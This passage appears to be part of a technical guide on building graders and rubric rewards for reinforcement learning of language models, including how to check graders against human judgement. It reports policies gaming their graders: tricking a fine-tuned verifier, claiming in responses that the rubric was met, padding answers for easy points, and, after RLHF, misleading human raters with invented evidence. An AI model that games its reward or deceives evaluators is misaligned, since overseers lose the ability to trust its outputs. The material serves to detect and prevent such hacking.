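Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set the team assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The team also trained on questions where the rule had made mistakes, so training on a typical collection would probably produce smaller gains. The team did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

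Huang and colleagues used a general model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. Their best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rule alone, but training took 25.7% longer, probably in large part because of the written reasoning. Among the answers the rule had rejected in one training collection, the grader accepted half of the correct ones, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The policy still improved with this grader, but when the grader was fine-tuned, a policy learned to trick it.

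### OpenAI's grader types

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to part of its fine-tuning service, shows one way to implement these choices in software. OpenAI is closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the evaluation platform is scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. The same designs can be used in other training software, since each grader is a function that takes a response and a reference and returns a score.

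- A string check returns 1 or 0. It can require the whole answer to match or only look for the reference somewhere inside it. The looser setting accepts "15" when the right answer is "5", and it accepts a reply that lists every possible answer.
- A text similarity grader measures how closely the wording matches. It would give "The refund was approved" and "The refund was not approved" similar scores.
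- A score model grader sends the response to another model with a prompt and asks for a number in a set range. Anything that isn't a number counts as 0.
- A Python grader runs the designer's own code, without network access and for at most two minutes. If the code crashes, the response scores 0, so a bug in the grader looks just like a wrong answer.
- A multigrader combines the others with a formula.

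OpenAI's example of a multigrader checks a name and an email address. It allows small misspellings in the name but requires an exact match for the email, then averages the two scores. A response with the right name and the wrong email still gets 0.5. Multiplying the scores instead would give any response with the wrong email a 0.

### Picking one

The designer can work down this table and stop at the first row that fits the task, because the graders in earlier rows are generally cheaper and harder to trick.

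| Task | Grader | Error to test for first |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer in a fixed form, such as a multiple-choice letter | Exact match, after removing stray spaces and punctuation | Right answers rejected over capitals or a full stop |
| A number or formula with a known value | Symbolic or numeric equivalence | Equivalent forms rejected, then near misses accepted |
| A program, or a change to a database | Hidden tests or a check of the final state | Valid solutions rejected |
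| A formal proof | Proof checker | Statements that are weaker than the problem or contradict themselves |
| A known answer that people can word in many ways | Equivalence rules, then a small model for rejections | Wrong or empty answers accepted by the model |
| An open-ended response with criteria that experts can list | Model with a rubric | Polished responses that miss the main criterion |
| No reference and no agreed criteria | Reward model or model judge, with regular human checks | Confident wrong answers accepted |

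Changing a task to move it up the table, for instance by keeping only questions with numerical answers, makes grading easier but narrows what the policy practises. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same rule-based grader on two sets of 5,000 questions. The model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on easily checked answers and 58.6% after training on harder-to-check ones. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as the harder-to-check training set, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Rewording a question to ask for a specific form, such as an angle in radians, makes the answer easier to check while keeping the question in the training set.

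## Writing rubrics for open-ended answers

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. No answer key could cover every good reply, but a pediatrician could list what a reply should contain and what it should avoid. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric holistic if it produces one overall judgement, analytic if it scores several dimensions separately, and atomic if it breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions. Most training experiments with rubrics use atomic ones.

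### Turning verdicts into a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a criterion a positive weight if it describes something good and a negative weight if it describes a fault. A grader decides which criteria the response meets, and then

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

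with every weight counted as positive. A small rubric for the baby with a fever might be:

- +5: tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor immediately
- +3: lists warning signs that call for an ambulance
- −4: suggests giving aspirin

The weights add up to 12. A reply scores (5 + 4)/12 = 9/12 if it sends the baby to a doctor and doesn't mention aspirin, but leaves out the warning signs. An empty reply still scores 4/12, because it doesn't suggest aspirin.

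HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, instead subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the positive points alone, which here add up to 8.

| Reply | Mahmoud and colleagues | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and warning signs, no aspirin | 12/12 | 8/8 |
| Doctor only, no aspirin | 9/12 | 5/8 |
| Doctor and warning signs, but suggests aspirin | 8/12 | 4/8 |
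| Empty | 4/12 | 0/8 |
| Warning signs only, and suggests aspirin | 3/12 | −1/8 |

*MetaRubric* (2026) also removes the free credit, by subtracting it before dividing. The choice of formula doesn't affect GRPO, because on any one task the scores in the two columns differ only by an offset and a scale factor, and GRPO's rescaling within each group cancels both. It does change the reported scores. Mahmoud and colleagues report one training run as a rise from 0.21 to 0.31 under HealthBench's formula and from 0.47 to 0.54 under their own.

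The formula does matter in designs that replace negative scores with 0. The last two replies in the table would then get the same reward, so training would not favor silence over bad advice about aspirin.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts wrote the rubrics for HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used experts for its benchmark of instruction following. The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, so that the criteria would match the prompt's intended meaning, and other people then reviewed the rubric in several rounds.

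Training needs rubrics for many thousands of prompts, so most teams have models write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to turn reference answers into rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric therefore gives 5 points for applying the formula for a full correction, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and fewer for explaining why a partial dose is safer.

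A rubric made this way also copies any mistake in its source. One of the science questions asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. A response that pointed out the strange word could lose those points.

To compare sources of rubrics, the same team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

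| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing the rubric without a reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points, leaving it barely above the score from a simple rating against the reference. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from the reference answer. In a similar test without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2% and rubrics by o3-mini to 32.4%, so a better rubric writer can make up part of the loss. The table has no error bars, and the 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is weak evidence that models write better rubrics than physicians.

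Rubrics also have to fit the question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise finds that human-written rubrics for specific questions are better at separating good responses from bad ones.

### Making rubrics harder to satisfy

A rubric that every good response satisfies gives GRPO nothing to compare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built about 110,000 rubrics in three stages to avoid this:

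1. A model drafts criteria from the question, a sample response and a list of principles for good rubrics.
2. Several different models do the same, and another step merges their drafts and resolves conflicts.
3. A model studies two excellent responses and adds criteria for whatever makes a response exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might gain a stricter companion about speed on unusual inputs.

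They measured each stage by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the resulting medical rubrics. Rubrics that one model wrote from the question alone led to a HealthBench score of 60.9. Also giving that model the sample response and principles raised the score to 63.8. Merging drafts raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. With supervised training before the rubric training, Qwen3-14B-Base reached 69.3, above the 67.2 of GPT-5, a much larger model.

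In another test, Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. This is good evidence that the content of a rubric matters. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which mostly reward what an answer includes, so a model can gain points by writing more. Li and colleagues' finished rubrics encourage longer answers too, since the medical and writing ones average more than 30 criteria, although their own principles call for 3 to 25.

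### Separate verdicts or one overall judgement

A grader can judge each criterion separately, with a formula combining the verdicts, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. Separate verdicts let a designer see which criteria a response failed. They also reduce random error, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains. If a grader makes independent errors on ten equally weighted criteria, the variance of the average is a tenth of the variance for one criterion. Errors with a common cause, such as a bias toward confident writing, don't average out.

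Separate verdicts can take a lot of compute if each needs its own request to the grader. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate which criteria are most informative about a response and judge only those. With half the criteria, their policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained with GRPO on full rubrics. A simpler approach is to request all the verdicts at once, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. When they graded each criterion in a separate request instead, agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

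*Rubrics as Rewards* got its strongest policies from a single overall rating, which needs no hand-set weights. The weights may not have added much in that paper, since removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a grader compare two responses on each criterion, score each comparison from −2 to 2, and average the scores. The grader only has to decide which response is better on each criterion. To have a response to compare against during training, they pick one rollout from the group at random and compare the others with it.

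### Measuring false credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub's rubrics to study the effects of training a policy against an imperfect grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while the strong grader agreed on 92.1% in each subject.

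Every 25 steps, they graded the policy's responses to 300 test questions and picked out the newly credited criteria, which the training grader accepted now but had not accepted at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

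If the policy gained credit for criteria worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejected 39 points' worth, the rate would be 39%.

| Subject | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. In medical runs with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter policies, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so larger policies did not avoid the problem.

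The exploitation rate can rise even if a policy is not getting better at exploiting its grader, because late in training the policy makes fewer real gains, and random grading errors that come and go make up more of the new credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and a stronger grader rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

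Other results do show that the medical run with the weak grader went wrong. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but by their scores the loss is about a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

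### How graders give false credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of 53,447 false credits from the four main runs, and a smaller model sorted them into three groups:

- Partial credit treated as full credit (36.0%). The criterion requires three warning signs, for example, and the response gives only two.
- Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%). The grader infers something that the response never says, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires.
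- Loose matching (29.4%). The response covers the right topic or a related idea but does not make the required claim.

The weak grader gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger grader therefore makes fewer of these errors without changing the mix, although using one model to describe all the errors may have made them look more alike.

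Grading instructions can give credit for partly meeting a criterion. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt, a reply doesn't have to include every example that a criterion introduces with "such as", "for example" or "including". A reply to the worried parent could therefore get full credit for "lists warning signs, including trouble breathing and a rash" without mentioning the rash. A designer who wants to require both signs should write a separate criterion for each.

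To catch credit for unstated content, *OPD Before RL* (2026) has the grader quote the text that supports each verdict and then checks the quoted lines. This also helps with another trick its policies learned in training, claiming in the response that the answer was correct or met the rubric. After 600 steps in one run, all eight responses got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between responses in those groups. *MetaRubric* suggests deleting the evidence for a criterion from a response and checking whether the grader still gives credit for that criterion.

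### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric in its instructions and writes ten responses to each of 300 questions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

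gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was best within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was best. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so watching it would not have shown when to stop the weak runs. But the benefit of stopping at the right time was modest. Across the three policy sizes in the weak medical setting, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, while choosing the one with the best training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

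In the same tests, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubrics, while the weak run never got above 0.38 without them. This suggests that the model could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded but lacked information about which points they would contain. During training, a policy in that position can raise its score by including more points, whether or not the user needs them.

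The gap compares the policy with its own attempt to satisfy the rubric, so it will still look good if satisfying the rubric makes responses worse.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

With the strong grader, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, so the run appeared successful. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained medical model with the original on 500 questions. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

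| Average rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers trace this reversal to the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, and criteria that check for errors or forbid something made up 8.6%. After training, responses met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer, had the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

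The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion tended to contain more claims and more wrong claims. The share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria a response met. The trained model may therefore make more mistakes mainly because it says more.

This explanation rests on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the decline disappeared. They also ran only one seed for each setting. The panel models matched medical experts' verdicts about as well as the strong training grader did, so the panel is a second opinion that could also be wrong.

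The reversal may also have been larger because the judges were instructed to score a response that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The effect was milder on HealthBench questions, where judges without the rubric preferred the original on 57% of the questions that had a clear winner.

### When easy points make up for a serious omission

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same medical reversal with another model, Qwen3-4B, using three seeds per method. Training on a weighted sum of RubricHub's criteria raised the HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But it lowered the score from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician criteria, which test whether a response gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and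 failed both physician criteria.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, because it lets a policy make up for missing the main decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. They found signs of this before training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase caused.

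They then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. In one version, they grouped related criteria, and a response earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. In the version they recommend, a model also rewrote each group as a single description with a "failure clause", which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

| Training reward | Physician criteria | HealthBench |
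|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating for the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss and adding an overall rating recovered nearly 40%, though neither changed the criteria. These results are stronger evidence about cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, but they leave most of the loss unexplained. Even with groups, a policy can offset failure in one group with points from another, and missing penalties may account for some of the rest.

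Supervised training on good responses from the same collection scored 66.3 on the physician criteria, higher than the untrained model, and about 35 on HealthBench. It lowered scores more on other tests, including a 12-point drop on graduate science questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. A designer with good sample responses should still try it as a comparison before spending money on a rubric reward.

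The reversal also depends on the subject. With a weighted sum, the corresponding scores fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Rules for writing a rubric

Each criterion should contain one requirement. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric asks for the patient's weight and "his critical pH, PCO2, and HCO3 values". A grader could easily accept a response that gives two of the four. Splitting it into four criteria would prevent that, but in a weighted sum the response could then earn points for each item separately. A sensible compromise is for the grader to judge each requirement separately and a program to give credit only if the whole group passes. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that combination, and neither did *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whose grouped versions had the grader give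 one verdict per group.

Groups of criteria shouldn't be too large. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups (sets of answers sampled for the same prompt) had identical rewards and provided no training signal.

A program should check any criterion that it can. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a fixed rule compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. The method also sets the whole reward to 0 if the response fails an essential criterion.

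The rubric should include penalties for the faults that matter most, such as dangerous advice, false claims and irrelevant material. Otherwise a policy loses nothing when its answers contain these faults. The direct evidence that penalties help is weak, though. Removing them made no difference in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and adding them in RubricHub lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the grader's poor accuracy when judging negative criteria. Both teams measured the effect by HealthBench scores, which could miss an improvement in conciseness or relevance. A designer should test how accurately the grader applies each penalty before adding that penalty to the rubric.

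Penalties are also easy to get backwards. Two example rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* each contain a criterion with a weight of −1. One describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks"), and the other describes avoiding a fault ("must not incorrectly assume"). If a grader reads both literally and the formula treats them alike, one of them will reward the fault. Every penalty should describe the fault, and a response that contains the fault should score lower than the same response without it.

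The designer can test the whole rubric in the same way before training, by grading a few dozen ordinary responses and then two altered versions of each, one with the most important sentence deleted and one with a list of loosely related facts added. If the deletion lowers scores by less than the list raises them, training will probably produce longer responses that bury or omit the main point.

During training, judges who don't see the rubric should compare the current policy with the original on held-out prompts. They should see each pair in both orders, because some judges favor whichever response comes first. With 100 prompts, the standard error for an even split is 5 percentage points, so a 78% preference for the original would stand out. The comparison needs more than one model judge, because judges can disagree widely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred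 the untrained model's science answers in 1.2% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%. When judges disagree that much, someone who knows the subject has to read the answers.

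## Checking the grader against human judgement

Before training, the designer needs to know how often the grader agrees with competent people about the policy's own answers. The designer can't learn this from a published accuracy figure, and measuring it takes days of careful reading.

### The procedure

1. Sample a few hundred of the policy's own rollouts on tasks like those in the training set, one rollout per task.
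2. Have two qualified people mark each answer separately against written criteria. They shouldn't see the grader's verdict, each other's marks or which checkpoint wrote the answer.
3. Measure how often the two people agree, and have a third person settle the disagreements.
4. Run the grader on the same answers, with exactly the prompt and settings that training will use, and compare its verdicts with the settled marks.
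5. Read every answer on which the grader and the people differ.

The first step matters because graders can be much less accurate on the policy's answers than on a benchmark's. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained on a public dataset correctly ranked 76% of that dataset's answer pairs, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was supposed to train, where chance is 50%.

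A grader that misgrades one answer to a question often misgrades the others, so extra rollouts of the same task add less information about the grader's accuracy than answers to new tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight rollouts. At that correlation the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 ≈ 4.7, so 200 answers from 25 tasks provide about as much information as 42 independent ones.

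The source of an answer is hard to hide. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files that their experts compared. They concede that experts may still have recognised OpenAI's models by their use of dashes, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### Two hundred answers

Suppose the marks come out like this:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
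|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Person fails | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The grader and the person agree on 160 of 200 answers, or 80%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a grader that passed everything would agree on 65%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

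If the person and the grader passed answers at random, at rates of 65% and 75%, they would both pass 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75% of answers and both fail 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.5%. Observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53. A grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and one that always agrees with the person gets 1.

Neither number shows which way the grader errs. Of the 70 answers that the person failed, the grader passed 30, a false positive rate of 43%. Of the 130 that the person passed, it failed 10, a false negative rate of 8%. This grader would reward nearly half of the policy's bad answers, even though it agrees with the person 80% of the time.

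Some papers report false positives as a share of all answers, so 30 false positives among 200 answers become 15%. Gupta and Joshi, for example, report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for the weak medical grader in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. These add up to 17.1%, the share of all verdicts on which that grader and the reference panel disagreed. Both figures must therefore be shares of all verdicts, and the false positive rate among unmet criteria must be higher than 10.3%.

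Agreement also depends on what share of answers are good. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, marks harder tasks on which only 20% of answers are good, agreement falls to 64%. Error rates carry over between sets of tasks better than agreement does, although they can change too.

The 43% comes from only 70 bad answers. Its standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 70) ≈ 5.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 12 points either way, from 31% to 54%. The false negative rate comes from 130 answers and is uncertain by about 5 points. Estimating the first figure to within 5 points would take around 375 bad answers, or more than 1,000 answers in all at this pass rate. That isn't necessary here, because a grader that passes even 31% of bad answers isn't ready to supply a reward. Marking more answers is useful when the result is close to the limit the designer has set.

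Some of the 30 disputed passes will be the person's mistakes. If a third reader finds that six of them were good answers, the false positive rate becomes 24 ÷ 64, or 37.5%. But rereading only the disagreements can make the grader look more accurate than it is, because it misses any mistakes that the grader and the person both made. The third reader should also check a sample of the 160 agreements.

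Once the designer has used these 200 answers to improve the grader's prompt, they are a development set, so it helps to mark 400 at the start and set half aside for the final estimate.

### How far people agree with one another

A grader's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree with each other. Suppose two markers each misjudge 10% of answers, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with each of them 82% of the time is about as reliable as another marker. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time, so a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

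GDPval is a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, usually one by a model and one by a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues then built an automatic grader from GPT-5. They scored each verdict as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts' scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement.

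Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. A gap of five points sounds small. But two people choosing winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts beat chance by about 21 points and the grader by about 16. The grader has roughly three quarters of the experts' advantage over guessing. (Ties and one-sided contests change the chance level somewhat.)

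The grader agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that it favors answers from its own model family. Experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Both the grader and the expert judgements used to check it may therefore become less reliable as a policy improves. The figures leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not handle well, for reasons such as needing internet access. OpenAI doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

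HealthBench includes a similar comparison. OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met a small set of shared criteria, then scored its grader, GPT-4.1, as if it were another physician. The grader did better than the average physician on five of the benchmark's seven themes and ranked in the upper half on six. This is good evidence that it can apply the shared criteria about as well as a physician, but weaker evidence for the roughly 48,000 criteria, many of them more specialised, that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

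When people disagree a lot, the first thing to check should be the criterion. If "explains the risks clearly" leaves open whether numbers are required, changing the grader's prompt won't settle the question.

### Testing judges on difficult cases

A random sample of answers contains many easy ones, on which any decent grader does well. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides two test sets for graders that compare an answer with a reference. At least two people marked every item, and another annotator settled disagreements. The ordinary set has 2,000 answers, half of them right. For the hard set, the team generated about 1.45 million answers, had five strong models judge them, and drew from those on which the models split three to two. After human marking, 1,000 remained, of which 709 were wrong.

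| Grader | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row is calculated from the share of wrong answers in each set, and GPT-4o's 72.6% looks poor beside it. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the hard set, which probably lowered its score. Even so, a judge that seems to need little improvement on ordinary answers can be close to useless on the contested ones that a training run also produces.

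Some of the most frequent errors involved answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference, or equations the model left unsimplified. A designer can add such cases to the sample on purpose, as long as their results stay separate from the overall error rates.

Rubric judges vary just as much. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 benchmark, RubricEval, that tested 18 judges on disputed rubric items. On the harder half, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good answers a judge passes and the share of bad answers it fails, so guessing scores 50%. The grader in the worked example would score 75%.

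### Why more judges may add little

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority vote. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

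The models mostly failed on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. This is the design effect again, with judges in place of related tasks. For nine judges it gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never take it past 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. A panel of three, a common choice for a reference grader, would have 1.7.

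The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 of the 1,000 items, they chose the wrong label 29 times.

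The panel's 72.0% still beats the average judge, which was right about 67.5% of the time, and nobody can know which judge is best without human marks to compare them on. Kohli chose a third of the items from those that divide people most, so correlations may be lower on clearer tasks, but a test on ordinary preference pairs gave almost the same result, 2.0 effective votes.

A designer with a fixed budget probably gains more from human marks that identify the best judge than from a sixth or seventh model. People's errors also overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on the first dataset was 5.8.

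### Criteria that change as people read

The procedure above assumes that the markers know what they are looking for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work this out while marking. They built a tool that suggested criteria for a task, asked the user to grade some outputs, and then picked the automatic checks that best matched those grades. Nine practitioners tried it. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect the researchers called criteria drift. Some criteria also depended on which outputs a person had seen.

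Suppose a pediatrician is marking replies to a parent whose baby has a fever. The first ten say to "contact a doctor if you are worried", and the pediatrician passes them. The eleventh says to go to a hospital tonight. The pediatrician now sees that the first ten were too weak, but has already marked them.

Nine users of one tool are a small basis for a general claim, but later work suggests that reading outputs first helps models write criteria too. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a model to write a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. In one, the model saw only the instruction. In the other, it first saw responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the response-based checklists were better 56% of the time and the instruction-only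 checklists 38%. Policies trained with the response-based checklists also did better on two of three tests of instruction following and equally well on the third.

The markers should read 30 or so answers together and argue about them before fixing the criteria and marking the real sample. If a criterion changes halfway through, they need to re-mark the earlier answers. It also helps to mix 20 early answers back in near the end. If the same person now marks five of them differently, that person's standard has changed, and some of the measured disagreement with the grader may come from that change.

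Drift isn't always progress. Somebody who has read 200 long, padded answers may stop noticing the padding.

### When people approve wrong answers

Consistent and confident markers can still be wrong, and training can make them wrong more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people approve of. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. The researchers knew which answers were correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. Although nobody had set out to train a deceptive model,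 the trained models defended wrong answers with more persuasive arguments and selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

The time limit matters because most people would catch more errors in an hour. The models are also old now. The problem has since appeared with model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment that trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check the result, and they reached a win rate of 89.6% in creative writing on a public benchmark. Reference graders therefore need checking too, whether they are people or models.

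One way to check human markers is to plant answers that are known to be wrong. If markers pass 6 of 40 planted errors, their false positive rate is about 15%, and no grader validated against them can be trusted to do better. The planted answers should come from the trained policy if possible, because a policy's mistakes become harder to spot as it learns what gets approved. Markers should also have enough time and whatever else they need to find errors, such as the source passage, a reference answer, or a way to run the code. For GDPval, experts had the reference files and wrote detailed justifications for their rankings. Two experts marking 200 answers this way would need more than 400 hours between them, so the sample for such tasks will have to be smaller.

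### Does agreement predict training results?

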